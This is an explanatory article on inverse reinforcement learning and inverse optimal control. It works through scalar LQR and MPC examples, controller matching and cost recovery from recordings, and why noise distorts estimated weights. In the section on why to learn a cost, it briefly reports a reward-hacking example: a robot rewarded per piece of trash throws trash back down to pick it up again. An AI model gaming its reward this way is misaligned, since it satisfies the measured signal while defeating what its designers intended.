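# Learning a controller's cost function from its behaviour, and why a low imitation loss may not reproduce that behaviour

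## Controllers, cost functions and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a cost function that a controller's recorded actions would minimise. Control engineers call the same task inverse optimal control, usually when they already have a mathematical model of the system. The recorded controller, called the demonstrator, may be industrial software, a human driver or a trained neural network. Engineers can build a new controller that minimises the inferred cost. Its actions often agree closely with the recorded ones, but it may behave quite differently once it runs the system itself.

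### Plants, policies and feedback

A thermostat illustrates the parts of a control system. The room and its heater are the plant, the physical or simulated system being controlled. The room's temperature is the state, and switching the heater on or off is the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off", and every controller is a policy.

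The heater changes the temperature, and the temperature determines what the heater does next. This mutual influence is called feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook, defines a system as closed loop when its parts influence each other in a cycle, and as open loop when something breaks the cycle. A heater on a timer runs in open loop, so it keeps heating through a warm afternoon.

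A plant with one number for its state and one for its action is enough to check most of the theory by hand:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Here x(t) is a deviation from some target at step t, and u(t) is the correction. Without any correction the deviation grows by 20% a step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and about 6.2 after ten steps. A linear controller applies u(t) = −K x(t), where the feedback gain K sets how strongly the action responds to the state. (In larger systems x and u are lists of numbers and K is a matrix.) Substituting the controller into the plant gives

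x(t+1) = (1.2 − K) x(t)

With K = 0.7, the deviation halves at every step. A rollout is a run of a policy in closed loop from a starting state; here, the rollout from x = 1 passes through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The loop is stable, meaning that deviations die out, for any K between 0.2 and 2.2. A gain of 0.1 is too weak, so the deviation still grows by 10% a step. A gain of 2.5 overcorrects, and the state swings from 1 to −1.3 to 1.69. FBSwiki lists the risk of causing instability among the drawbacks of feedback, although feedback can also stabilise an unstable system.

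### Costs, LQR and MPC

A cost function assigns a number c(x, u) to each state and action, and an optimal controller minimises the total over time:

J = c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + c(x(2), u(2)) + …

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, researchers usually maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a quadratic cost on a linear plant. For the plant above the cost is c(x, u) = q x² + r u², where q prices deviation and r prices effort. Write P x² for the smallest total cost still to come from state x. The best action then minimises the cost of the present step plus the cost of everything after it:

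P x² = minimum over u of [ q x² + r u² + P (1.2x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives a linear feedback, u = −K x, with

K = 1.2 P / (r + P)  and  P = q + 1.44 r P / (r + P)

If q = 0.56 and r = 1, then P = 1.4 solves the equation and K is exactly 0.7, the gain that halves the deviation. Raising q to 1 penalizes deviation more heavily and increases K to about 0.79.

Real plants have limits, and an LQR ignores them. Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits by planning. At each step it measures the state x(t) and solves

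minimise over u₀, …, u₍N−1₎:  c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x₍N−1₎, u₍N−1₎) + V(x₍N₎)

subject to x₀ = x(t), xᵢ₊₁ = 1.2 xᵢ + uᵢ and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0

The function g expresses the limits, and V represents the cost of what happens after the N planned steps. The controller applies only the first action, u₀, then measures again and replans.

Suppose the action may not exceed 0.5 in size and the state may not exceed 3. A state of 2.8 is within the limit, but even the largest allowed action only slows its growth, and the state rises to 2.86, 2.93 and then 3.02, which exceeds the limit. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that satisfying the constraints now does not ensure that any later action can satisfy them. A controller has to look several steps ahead to avoid such states.

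### Learning from recordings

A demonstration is a sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. The most direct way to use it is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded pairs by supervised learning and involves no cost function. The fit minimises an imitation loss, an average discrepancy between what the learner does and what the demonstrator did. A common choice is the mean squared action error. For N recorded pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) and a learned policy π,

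L(π) = (1/N) Σ ‖π(xᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

Suppose the demonstrator follows u = −0.7x and is recorded at the states 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A learner that follows u = −0.6x makes errors of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 at those states, so its loss, the mean squared error, is about 0.0044. This loss evaluates the learner only at states the demonstrator visited. Other versions of the loss compare a whole trajectory planned by the learner with the recorded one.

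IRL infers a cost function from the demonstrator's actions. Most methods fix a list of features φ(x, u) in advance and search for weights w, so that the cost is c(x, u) = wᵀφ(x, u). For the scalar plant, the features could be x² and u², with q and r as the weights. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford course notes on robot autonomy, uses rewards instead of costs and requires weights under which no policy does better than the demonstrator's. It also points out that w = 0 meets this condition trivially, since every policy is then equally good. Identifiability is the question of whether data can determine the cost or only narrow it down to a set of alternatives.

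### Why learn the cost of a controller that already works

Learning a controller's cost function needs a reason, because a copy of the controller is often enough. Schoellig and colleagues describe engineers who train a neural network to imitate an MPC because the network runs much faster. These engineers already know the cost, and behaviour cloning meets their needs. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, add that methods which learn the policy directly generally converge faster than IRL. These methods also avoid the ill-posed problem of recovering a reward when many rewards produce similar behaviour.

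One reason to learn a controller's cost function is to add constraints. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) addresses the case where engineers have a well-tuned linear controller and want MPC only to enforce limits, keeping the old control law whenever no limit is active. In the scalar example, an MPC with stage cost 0.56x² + u² and final cost V(x) = 1.4x² applies exactly −0.7x as long as that plan respects every limit. Hartley and Maciejowski (2011), in *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers*, extend the idea to controllers that receive only sensor outputs and must estimate the state. *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Inverse Matching for a Wave Energy Converter* applies it to a device for which engineers already understand the best unconstrained control law well.

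The plant may also change. Suppose the uncontrolled deviation now grows by 80% a step instead of 20%. The copied gain of 0.7 leaves a growth factor of 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, so the deviation keeps growing. Minimising the old cost, 0.56x² + u², on the new plant gives a gain of about 1.35, and the deviation shrinks by more than half each step. This is the standard argument for IRL, but the evidence supports it only under some conditions. Adams and colleagues report a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in which IRL clearly did better than direct imitation when the dynamics changed or the reward was simple. With a complicated reward and unchanged dynamics, estimating the reward made performance worse. According to an earlier survey, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learned reward should remain a useful basis when the new agent or problem differs mildly from the old one.

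A learned cost function can also be used to predict behaviour without imitating it. An automated car merging into traffic has to predict how other drivers will respond, including in situations that its recordings do not cover. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that uses IRL to forecast this kind of interactive driving.

Finally, a designer may want to know the cost function itself, because an agent trained on a reward may not do what the reward was meant to encourage. *Imitation Learning* gives the example of a robot rewarded for each piece of trash it collects, which may throw the trash back on the ground and pick it up again. A cost function inferred from this behaviour could show that the robot is maximising pickups and giving no weight to a clean floor. A wrong cost function would not serve this purpose, even if it reproduced every action.

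### From Kalman's question to IRL

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) studied this problem before it had its current name. Given a control law, Kalman sought every performance index, or cost, that the law minimises. He solved this fully for the restricted case of a linear plant and controller that do not change over time, with measurable states, a quadratic cost and a single control variable. He did not need recordings because the control law was known exactly.

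Control theorists then used inverse optimality mainly as a design tool, without demonstrations. According to Adams and colleagues, the equations for an optimal nonlinear controller were hard to solve, so designers started with an energy-like function that certifies stability and treated it as the optimal value of some cost.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning. Adams and colleagues summarise Russell's problem as determining the reward an agent optimises, given its behaviour over time in varying circumstances, the information it receives, and a model of its environment. Russell offered no algorithm. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given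 policy is optimal, then presented three algorithms. Two assume that the entire policy is known, one for rewards listed state by state and the other for rewards built from features. The third does not need the full policy, but it still needs a model of how actions change the state.

The field never quite settled on a name. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) prefers "inverse optimal control" to "inverse reinforcement learning", arguing that reinforcement learning treats the plant as unknown, while most of these methods assume it is known. Adams and colleagues regard the two names as essentially interchangeable in work since 2012.

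### Three aims that come apart

Papers on learning from demonstrations pursue three aims, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

- Matching recorded actions means achieving a low imitation loss. It guarantees neither similar behaviour in closed loop nor the right cost, because the learner will reach states the demonstrator never visited and because different costs can call for the same actions in the states it did visit.
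- Matching closed-loop behaviour means that the learner's rollouts resemble the demonstrator's. It does not guarantee matching actions, since two heaters can share the work in different ways and keep a room at the same temperature, and it does not guarantee the right cost, since different costs can produce identical rollouts.
- Recovering the true cost means finding what the demonstrator actually minimises. It guarantees neither matching actions nor matching behaviour, because the demonstrator may minimise its cost imperfectly and the learner may minimise it with a wrong model of the plant.

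The scalar plant gives an example of each failure. Suppose the demonstrator, with its gain of 0.7, kept the state within 0.01 of zero throughout the recordings. A learner that applies no control then has a mean squared error of at most 0.000049, but it lets the deviation grow by 20% a step. Bagnell describes the same kind of failure in a driving game. A simple linear predictor of the steering angle was adequate for the task, and its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors, but the car still drove off the road.

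Different costs can produce the same behaviour. The controller u = −0.7x brings the cost c(x, u) = (u + 0.7x)² to zero, so its optimal rollouts are identical to those of 0.56x² + u² on the original plant. On the plant that grows by 80% a step, its optimal controller is still u = −0.7x, and the state grows without bound. An engineer who recovered this cost could imitate the original behaviour perfectly but would gain nothing from transferring the cost to the new plant.

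If the learner has the correct cost, 0.56x² + u², but a slightly wrong model in which the plant grows by 10% a step, it computes a gain of about 0.61 instead of 0.7. Its actions then differ from the demonstrator's in every state except zero. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between what a method assumes about the plant or the demonstrator and what is true.

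## Recovering a quadratic cost from a known linear controller

In the simplest version of the inverse problem, an engineer knows the plant and the exact feedback gain K, so needs no recordings. The task is to find a quadratic cost whose LQR has that gain. For the scalar plant this takes a few lines of algebra, which also show that some stabilising controllers have no such cost.

### Solving the LQR equations in reverse

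Take the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), with a = 1.2, and the cost q x² + r u². Multiplying q and r by the same positive number does not change the best action, so only their ratio matters and r can stay at 1. The LQR equations are then

K = aP / (1 + P)  and  P = q + a²P / (1 + P)

where P x² is still the smallest total cost from state x. The first equation does not contain q, and it rearranges to

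P = K / (a − K)

The fraction in the second equation equals aK, so q = P − aK. Since K = P(a − K), this becomes

q = P (1 − a(a − K))

For K = 0.7, these formulas give P = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and q = 1.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.56. These values satisfy the second LQR equation (the Riccati equation), because its right-hand side is 0.56 + 1.44 × 1.4/2.4 = 0.56 + 0.84 = 1.4, which equals P.

| Gain K | Factor applied to the deviation each step | P | q |
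|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.027 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | −5 | −6.8 |

The gains 0.3 and 1.5 both stabilise the plant, but each requires a negative q, which makes the cost fall as the state moves away from its target.

A gain of 1.5 takes a deviation of 1 to −0.3, whereas an action of −0.9 would take it to 0.3. Because the cost is quadratic, the two states have the same future cost, but the first action adds 2.25 in effort and the second only 0.81. A gain of 0.3 is wasteful because the plant is unstable, so a deviation corrected too slowly needs more correction in total. Starting from a deviation of 1, the squared actions under this gain add up to about 0.47. A gain of 0.367 lowers that sum to 0.44 and also removes the deviation faster, so its total cost is lower for any nonnegative q.

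A gain of 0.367 is the smallest this kind of cost can produce. It occurs at q = 0, where the cost penalises only effort but the state must still return to zero. As q grows, the gain approaches 1.2, which would remove the whole deviation in one step. Stabilising gains run from 0.2 to 2.2, so more than half of them are not optimal for any cost of the form q x² + r u² with q at least 0.

### Kalman's condition

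Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had already asked which cost functions lead to a given optimal policy, and gave methods for solving some simple cases. A year later, Kalman solved the single-input case with a test based on a quantity called the return difference. Suppose an engineer cuts the feedback loop at the actuator and feeds in a steady sine wave. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back altered. The return difference is the wave sent in minus the wave that comes back, as a fraction of the wave sent in. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. Feedback that meets this condition never amplifies a disturbance entering at the actuator.

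Kalman's bound of one applies in continuous time. For the plant dx/dt = 0.2x + u with u = −Kx, the squared size of the return difference at frequency ω is

(ω² + (K − 0.2)²) / (ω² + 0.04)

This is at least one at every frequency when K is 0.4 or more. Stability requires only that K be above 0.2, so an optimal gain is at least twice the stability limit. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) gives the general result that linear controllers that are optimal for a quadratic cost have a gain margin from one half to infinity. Their loops tolerate an actuator that delivers half the commanded action, or many times more. Showing that a controller passes Kalman's test therefore also shows that it has this robustness.

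Controllers that act in discrete steps need a different test, because they cannot revise an action until the next measurement. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives one for single-input plants. On the scalar plant, the return difference for K = 0.7 drops to about 0.68 for a signal that changes sign at every step, yet 0.7 is optimal. The gain margin is also no longer infinite, since multiplying the gain by 3.2 takes it past 2.2 and makes the loop unstable.

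### Adding a cross term

All these restrictions come from a cost that prices the state and the action separately. A more general quadratic cost also contains their product:

c(x, u) = Q x² + 2S x u + R u²

Hartley and Maciejowski trace the idea to Kreindler and Jameson, who noted in 1972 that costs with such a cross term can reproduce any state feedback gain. In *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, Mario Zanon and Alberto Bemporad prove a stronger version, that every linear feedback that stabilises a linear plant is the LQR for some positive-definite cost. A positive-definite cost is above zero unless the state and action are both zero, so it never rewards a deviation.

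Their proof treats the existing controller as part of the plant. Let v = u + Kx be the departure from the controller's action. The plant becomes x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + B v(t), where A and B multiply the state and the action in the original plant. It is stable when v = 0, and the task is to find a cost that makes v = 0 the best choice in every state.

1. Choose any positive price on the state. Because the loop is stable, the total along a rollout with v = 0 is finite, and it has the form P x².
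2. A small departure v might lower this future total. Add a product of x and v to the cost that exactly cancels the possible saving.
3. Set the price on v² high enough to make the whole cost positive definite.
4. Replace v with u + Kx to obtain a cost in the original variables.

For K = 0.3 the deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each step. A state price of 0.19 makes P equal to 1, since 0.19 + 0.81 = 1. The cancelling term is −1.8xv, and the price on v² must exceed 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. Choosing 5 and substituting v = u + 0.3x gives

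c(x, u) = 0.1x² + 1.2xu + 5u²

We can check this cost by adding the future cost P x(t+1)², which is (1.2x + u)². The sum is x² + 6(u + 0.3x)², which has its minimum value, x², at u = −0.3x, so P = 1 as required. The same steps for K = 1.5 give the cost 4.06x² + 3.6xu + u².

For larger plants, Zanon and Bemporad compute the cost with a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem in which certain matrices must remain positive semidefinite. Solvers can find its global optimum. The program starts from the cost (u + Kx)ᵀ Γ (u + Kx), which is zero whenever the action is the controller's own, and adds xᵀPx − x₊ᵀPx₊, where x₊ is the next state. Summed over a rollout that ends at zero, the added terms cancel except for the first, which depends only on the starting state. They therefore leave the optimal controller unchanged, and can turn a cost that is zero along the controller's path into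 a positive-definite one. The resulting weights are

Q = KᵀΓK + P − AᵀPA,  S = ΓK − BᵀPA,  R = Γ − BᵀPB

and the program is

minimise β over Γ, P and β, subject to I ≼ H ≼ βI and I ≼ P ≼ βI

H is the matrix containing Q, S and R, and I is the identity matrix. I ≼ H ≼ βI means that all eigenvalues of H lie between 1 and β. Many costs match the same controller, and a small β selects one whose largest and smallest eigenvalues are not too far apart, which avoids numerical trouble when an MPC later uses it. Zanon and Bemporad also tried solving for Q, S, R and P directly. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the direct one was harder to solve, and the solvers sometimes failed.

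### A PID controller and an unstable gain

The cross term matters for ordinary industrial controllers too. A PID controller computes its action from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, without using a cost function. Zanon and Bemporad used a plant whose output follows y(k) = 1.8y(k−1) + 1.2y(k−2) + u(k−1). They wrote the controller as a feedback on two past outputs, the accumulated output and the previous action.

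A first PID tuning, with gains of about [5.38, 2.84, 0.25, 2.37], has a matching cost without a cross term. The gain [4, 2, 0.15, 1.6] also stabilises the plant but has no such cost. With the cross term allowed, the program finds a positive-definite cost for this gain. The largest eigenvalue of that cost is about 30 times its smallest, a ratio unlikely to cause numerical difficulties.

The theorem covers only stabilising gains, and Zanon and Bemporad warn that the matching step can appear to succeed for others. Their example has A = 0.9, B = 0.1 and K = −2, so the state grows by 10% a step. The cost (u − 2x)² is zero whenever u = 2x, and K = −2 satisfies its Riccati equation with P = 0. But the equation has a second solution, P = 21 with K = −0.0909, which stabilises the plant and is the one an LQR design returns. An engineer who checked only that the original gain satisfied the equation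 would get a different controller from the one intended. Recomputing the gain from the finished cost reveals the mistake. The semidefinite program also reveals it, because it requires both P and the stage cost to be positive. P x² would then have to fall at every step, which is impossible while the state is growing.

### What a matching cost reveals about purpose

Suppose a technician sets the gain to 0.3 by turning a knob until the deviation settles. The technician used no cost function, but the construction above still returns 0.1x² + 1.2xu + 5u². This equals 5(u + 0.12x)² + 0.028x², so most of the cost comes from departures from a gain of 0.12, which is too weak to stabilise the plant. It would be odd to call this cost the technician's objective. The search succeeds for every stabilising linear controller, so its success is not evidence that the designer was minimising anything.

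A search for a cost without the cross term can fail, so finding one is somewhat more informative. In continuous time, such a cost also guarantees the gain margin described above, which a cost with a cross term does not. For example, a gain of 0.3 is optimal for the cost just given, but the loop becomes unstable if the actuator delivers only half the commanded action. Even a match without the cross term is better evidence about the controller than about what its designer wanted, because Zanon and Bemporad's first PID tuning has such a match and PID tuning does not require writing down a cost.

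### Controller matching for MPC

To add constraints to a working controller with MPC, engineers need a matching cost and its P, but they don't need to know the controller's original purpose. They also require each plan to end in a region from which the old controller would respect every limit. When a limit is active, the MPC minimises a weighted departure from the old controller. The weights depend on which matching cost the engineers chose, so that choice then affects behaviour.

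In Zanon and Bemporad's simulation of the first PID tuning, the PID controller broke limits on both the action and the output. Clipping its action to the allowed range left the output unstable. The matched MPC stayed within both limits, and returned to the PID's actions once the output reached a region where the PID would not break the limits.

Wahlgreen, Jørgensen and Zanon (2022), in *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Monte Carlo Simulation and Controller Matching*, applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor that runs best about two degrees above its minimum temperature. They first tuned a PI controller (a PID without the rate-of-change term) by running three million closed-loop simulations in about 90 seconds. Tuning an MPC directly would have been much slower, because an MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step. In one comparison over 100 noisy runs, the PI controller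 spent 12.18% of the time out of range and the matched MPC 0.044%. However, the PI tuning had minimised a combined measure of tracking error and changes in the action, and this measure was about 22% higher under the MPC.

*Robust Tuning of Model Predictive Control for MMC-Based High-Voltage Power Systems* (Reyes Dreke, Rane and Lekić, 2026) applies this approach to converters for high-voltage direct-current transmission, whose electrical properties can differ considerably from their rated values. It first computes a gain that stabilises every plant within a bounded set of uncertainties, then searches for MPC weights that reproduce this gain as closely as possible over a five-step horizon. It does not require an exact match because the MPC cost has no cross term.

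They tested the controller on a real-time digital simulator and varied the converter's component values. Unwanted harmonics in the grid current stayed below 4 amperes, compared with up to 350 amperes for an MPC whose LQR weights they had chosen by trial and error. The normal current was about 640 amperes. With components at their rated values, the two controllers tracked active power almost identically, but the matched one took longer to settle reactive power. The advantage under uncertainty therefore comes mainly from the robust gain. Matching carries this gain into an MPC without adding computation at each time step.

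### When the gain and the plant come from data

If the gain is not known, engineers can estimate it from recordings and then solve the same kind of equations. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, estimate both the gain and the closed-loop dynamics by least squares. Once these numbers are fixed, the optimality conditions are linear in the unknown P and Q. For the scalar plant with K = 0.7 and r = 1, they are

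P = q + 0.49 + 0.25P  and  0.7(1 + P) = 1.2P

which again give P = 1.4 and q = 0.56.

Nguyen and Dao then add a condition to ensure that the recovered cost yields a stabilising controller. For the scalar plant it requires, for every x and u,

q x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² ≥ P x²

The condition requires that P x² never exceed the cost of one step plus its own value at the next state. This makes P x² a lower bound on the total cost of any rollout that returns to zero. The largest P that satisfies the condition gives the true optimal cost and the stabilising gain. For example, when q = 0, both P = 0 and P = 0.44 solve the Riccati equation. Choosing the larger value gives the stabilising gain of 0.367 and rules out P = 0, which corresponds to doing nothing while the state grows. In matrix form the condition is convex, so a single semidefinite program can combine it with the matching equations, whereas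 earlier methods alternated between updating the cost and the controller.

An inaccurate gain estimate can leave these equations with no solution, so Nguyen and Dao also propose a relaxed version that minimises the gain mismatch instead of requiring it to be zero. In a simulated power system with three states, their exact formulations recovered the demonstrator's gain to about 15 decimal places when the estimate was perfect. When the estimate was off by 0.5, the recovered gain was off by 0.63. For the relaxed version that works from data, Nguyen and Dao report an error of 0.000017 in the same test. That figure is hard to interpret, because the method's only information about the demonstrator was the faulty estimate, and they do not explain how the method could correct the estimate so well.

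Working without a plant model also requires data in which the action is not always the same multiple of the state. If the recorded action is always −0.7x, the recordings show only that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which is not enough to separate the plant's own growth from the effect of the action. Nguyen and Dao therefore apply varied inputs to the learner's plant and estimate its dynamics from the responses.

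The learner's plant may also differ from the demonstrator's. In this case, Nguyen and Dao keep the demonstrator's closed-loop behaviour and look for a new gain and cost that produce it on the learner's plant. The cost may need a cross term between state and control. Suppose the demonstrator halves the deviation at each step, but the learner's plant reduces it to 40% without any control. To match the demonstrator, the learner's controller would have to push the state away from its target, which is not optimal under any cost of the form q x² + r u² with q at least 0.

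In their simulation of a changed plant, the closed-loop mismatch was below one millionth, compared with 3.4 for an earlier iterative method without a cross term. The weights they print may reproduce the behaviour, but they violate their own requirement that the cost never be negative. For example, when the third state is 1, the other states are 0 and the action is 2.672, the stage cost is about −6.6.

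Nguyen and Dao also fit a single cost to a population of randomly altered plants. Controllers designed from the fitted cost produced less variable trajectories than controllers designed from the demonstrator's true cost, but at the level of variation used in training, their average response was slightly further from the demonstrator's. The true cost may not be the best choice for an engineer who cares most about consistency.

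One can also infer the plant and the cost together from the demonstrator's recordings alone, but the answer is generally not unique. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 0.92x(t) + 0.6u(t) with cost 1.26x² + u² produces the same states and actions as the original plant with cost 0.56x² + u². In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) accept this ambiguity and look for any plant and cost that reproduce the behaviour. They turn this search into a convex problem and prove that their algorithm converges at a rate proportional to 1/k after k iterations.

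A gain that changes over time can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator on the original scalar plant minimises 0.56x² + u² up to a fixed end time, with no cost on the final state. Its last three gains are about 0.62, 0.43 and 0, because corrections reduce the total cost less as the end approaches. Those steps multiply the deviation by 0.58, 0.77 and 1.2, and any two of the three pairs of gain and multiplier determine both plant coefficients. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) gives conditions under which this works in continuous time. The recordings must start from sufficiently varied states, the gain must vary enough, and the final cost must be a known multiple of the running state cost. A further condition ensures that only one set of weights, up to scale, fits the gains. Under these conditions the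 data determine the true plant and the true cost, although the error bounds grow rapidly as the variation in the gain shrinks. The result also assumes that the demonstrator minimises a quadratic cost without a cross term.

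## Fitting cost weights to recorded trajectories

When the plant is nonlinear, or the demonstrator plans around limits, there is no single gain K from which to compute a cost. An engineer can instead use recordings and a model of the plant to fit the weights θ on a chosen list of features. One method, residual minimisation, finds the weights under which the recorded trajectory comes closest to satisfying the equations that define an optimum. Another, two-level optimisation, plans a trajectory with trial weights, compares it with the recording and adjusts the weights. Residual minimisation takes much less computation, but errors in the recordings can badly distort the weights it finds.

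### Residual minimisation

If a trajectory is optimal, no small change that the plant allows can lower its total cost. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this as equations, with an extra unknown, called a multiplier, for each constraint. For the scalar plant with the cost q x² + r u² and no limits, they are

2r u(t) + λ(t+1) = 0

λ(t) = 2q x(t) + 1.2 λ(t+1)

The multiplier λ(t) is the rate at which the cost from step t onwards rises with x(t). The first equation requires that a small change in the action change the cost of effort and the later costs by equal and opposite amounts. The second equation computes λ backwards in time. The same equations follow from Pontryagin's principle, the standard optimality condition in control theory, where λ is called the costate.

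Substituting the recorded states and actions leaves only q, r and the multipliers unknown, and the equations are linear in them. This also holds for nonlinear plants if the model is known and the cost is a weighted sum of features.

Take two steps of the demonstrator with gain 0.7, starting from x(0) = 1. The recording contains u(0) = −0.7, x(1) = 0.5 and u(1) = −0.35, which give three equations:

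λ(1) = 1.4r,  λ(2) = 0.7r,  λ(1) = q + 1.2 λ(2)

Together they give 1.4r = q + 0.84r, so q = 0.56r, the same ratio that the LQR equations gave when K was known. All-zero weights are again a trivial solution, so the method needs a normalisation, such as r = 1 or weights that sum to 1.

Real recordings rarely satisfy all the equations at once, so the method chooses the weights and multipliers together to minimise the sum of the squared residuals, the amounts by which the equations fail to hold. This least-squares problem can be solved without planning any trajectories.

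*Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) compared a continuous-time version of residual minimisation with three methods that repeatedly solve planning problems. On linear plants with perfect recordings, residual minimisation took 4 seconds and recovered the weights to within numerical precision. A two-level method from Mombaur, Truong and Laumond (2010) took 280 seconds and solved 129 planning problems. Its trajectories matched the recordings almost perfectly, but its weights were slightly wrong.

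### How long a recording must be

The two-step example had three independent equations and four unknowns, which is just enough to fix the weights up to scale. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, turn this count into a general test. They eliminate every multiplier except the last, which represents all costs after the recording ends. The remaining equations have the form

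H [θ; λ] = 0

where the "recovery matrix" H depends only on the recording, the plant model and the features. For s features and n states, the weights are determined up to scale if H has rank s + n − 1. Each step adds one equation per action, so with m actions a recording must contain at least (s + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up. For the scalar plant this is (2 + 1 − 1)/1 = 2.

A recording of the minimum length may still not give the required rank. A demonstrator resting at x = 0 with u = 0 satisfies the optimality equations for every q and r, so this data cannot determine the weights, however long the recording. Adding features can also make the required rank unreachable. If the cost is q x² + 2c x u + r u², the recorded rollout constrains the weights only through q = 0.56r − 0.1c, and more data from the same controller will not separate the costs that satisfy this equation. If the feature list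 omits something the demonstrator cares about, H tends to reach full rank s + n, which leaves only the zero solution. Engineers can treat full rank as a warning that the list is incomplete.

Noise makes the required recording much longer than the minimum. Jin and colleagues simulated a two-joint robot arm with four states, two torques and two features, for which the formula gives a minimum of three steps. Because noise gives almost any matrix full rank, they waited until the second-smallest singular value of H was 100 times the smallest. This took an average of 65 steps at their lowest noise level and 289 at the highest, out of 2,000 in the full movement. The error in the weights stayed below 0.2%. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level raised the average from 101 steps to 414.

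The fitted weights also depend on where the recording stops. If an engineer treats the two-step recording as complete and assumes that no cost follows x(2) = 0.25, this adds the equation λ(2) = 0.5q, which contradicts the others. With r = 1, the least-squares estimate of q then becomes about 0.86 instead of 0.56. Jin and colleagues found similar errors in methods that leave out the later costs. On a linear plant with true weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, these methods gave 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 when the recording began after the most informative steps and stopped before the end of the trajectory. The recovery matrix gave the correct weights after about 20 steps, wherever the recording began.

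### Why noise distorts the weights

More data does not always correct the effect of noise. In the two-step example with r = 1, eliminating the multipliers leaves

q x(1) = 1.2u(1) − u(0) = 0.28

Suppose an engineer records the same two steps many times, measuring the actions exactly but x(1) with a sensor error of standard deviation 0.25. The least-squares estimate is 0.28 times the average of x(1), divided by the average of x(1)². The sensor error leaves the first average at 0.5 but raises the second from 0.25 to 0.3125, so with more recordings the estimate converges to 0.448 instead of 0.56. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 instead of fixing r gives a ratio of about 0.48, so the choice of normalisation now affects the answer, which it doesn't with exact data.

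Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, because the noise is in the numbers that multiply the unknown. The distortion grows with the square of the noise, so a sensor error of 0.05 would lower the estimate by only 1%. This may be why Jin and colleagues saw so little harm, since their largest noise was 0.001, or about 0.06 degrees for a joint angle. Noise is a bigger problem in human-movement data, because cameras record positions, while the features often involve velocities, torques or jerk, which must be computed from those positions. At 100 samples a second, an error of 0.1 degrees in each angle becomes about 14 degrees per second in the computed velocity.

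Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, conclude from earlier studies that researchers should not use residual minimisation in its present form on human movement. One of those studies, *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), examines the singular values of the KKT equations at different noise levels. By Bečanović and colleagues' account, noise of 0.1 degrees was enough to cause large errors in both the weights and the trajectories. They add that researchers who use residual minimisation have rarely planned new trajectories with the recovered weights and compared them with the data. They also cite a proof of statistical inconsistency by Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, who warn in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) that inconsistent estimators may predict poorly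 even with a lot of data.

Limits on the state or action cause another problem. The KKT conditions give each limit a multiplier, which must be zero unless the trajectory is exactly at the limit. Suppose the largest allowed action is 0.5 and the demonstrator uses all of it, but the recording shows 0.49. The method then sets the multiplier to zero and has to account for the small action with a high weight on effort. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) makes the general point that, with continuous noise, a recorded point has zero probability of lying exactly on a limit.

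In *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) keep the KKT conditions but account for the noise explicitly. They prove that their estimator is consistent for linear plants with zero-mean additive noise, linear constraints and quadratic features.

Bečanović and colleagues propose a different repair, which they call a single-level method. It searches for the weights, a clean trajectory z and its multipliers at the same time:

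minimise ‖z − recording‖² subject to the KKT conditions holding exactly for z and θ

The noisy recording now appears only in the loss, and the optimality equations apply to the fitted trajectory. Bečanović and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm reaching for a target, with five features and noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees in each joint. The error in the recovered trajectory grew roughly in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.37 degrees. In some runs the trajectory fitted well but the weights were wrong. The researchers attribute this to features with similar effects, such as joint velocity and jerk.

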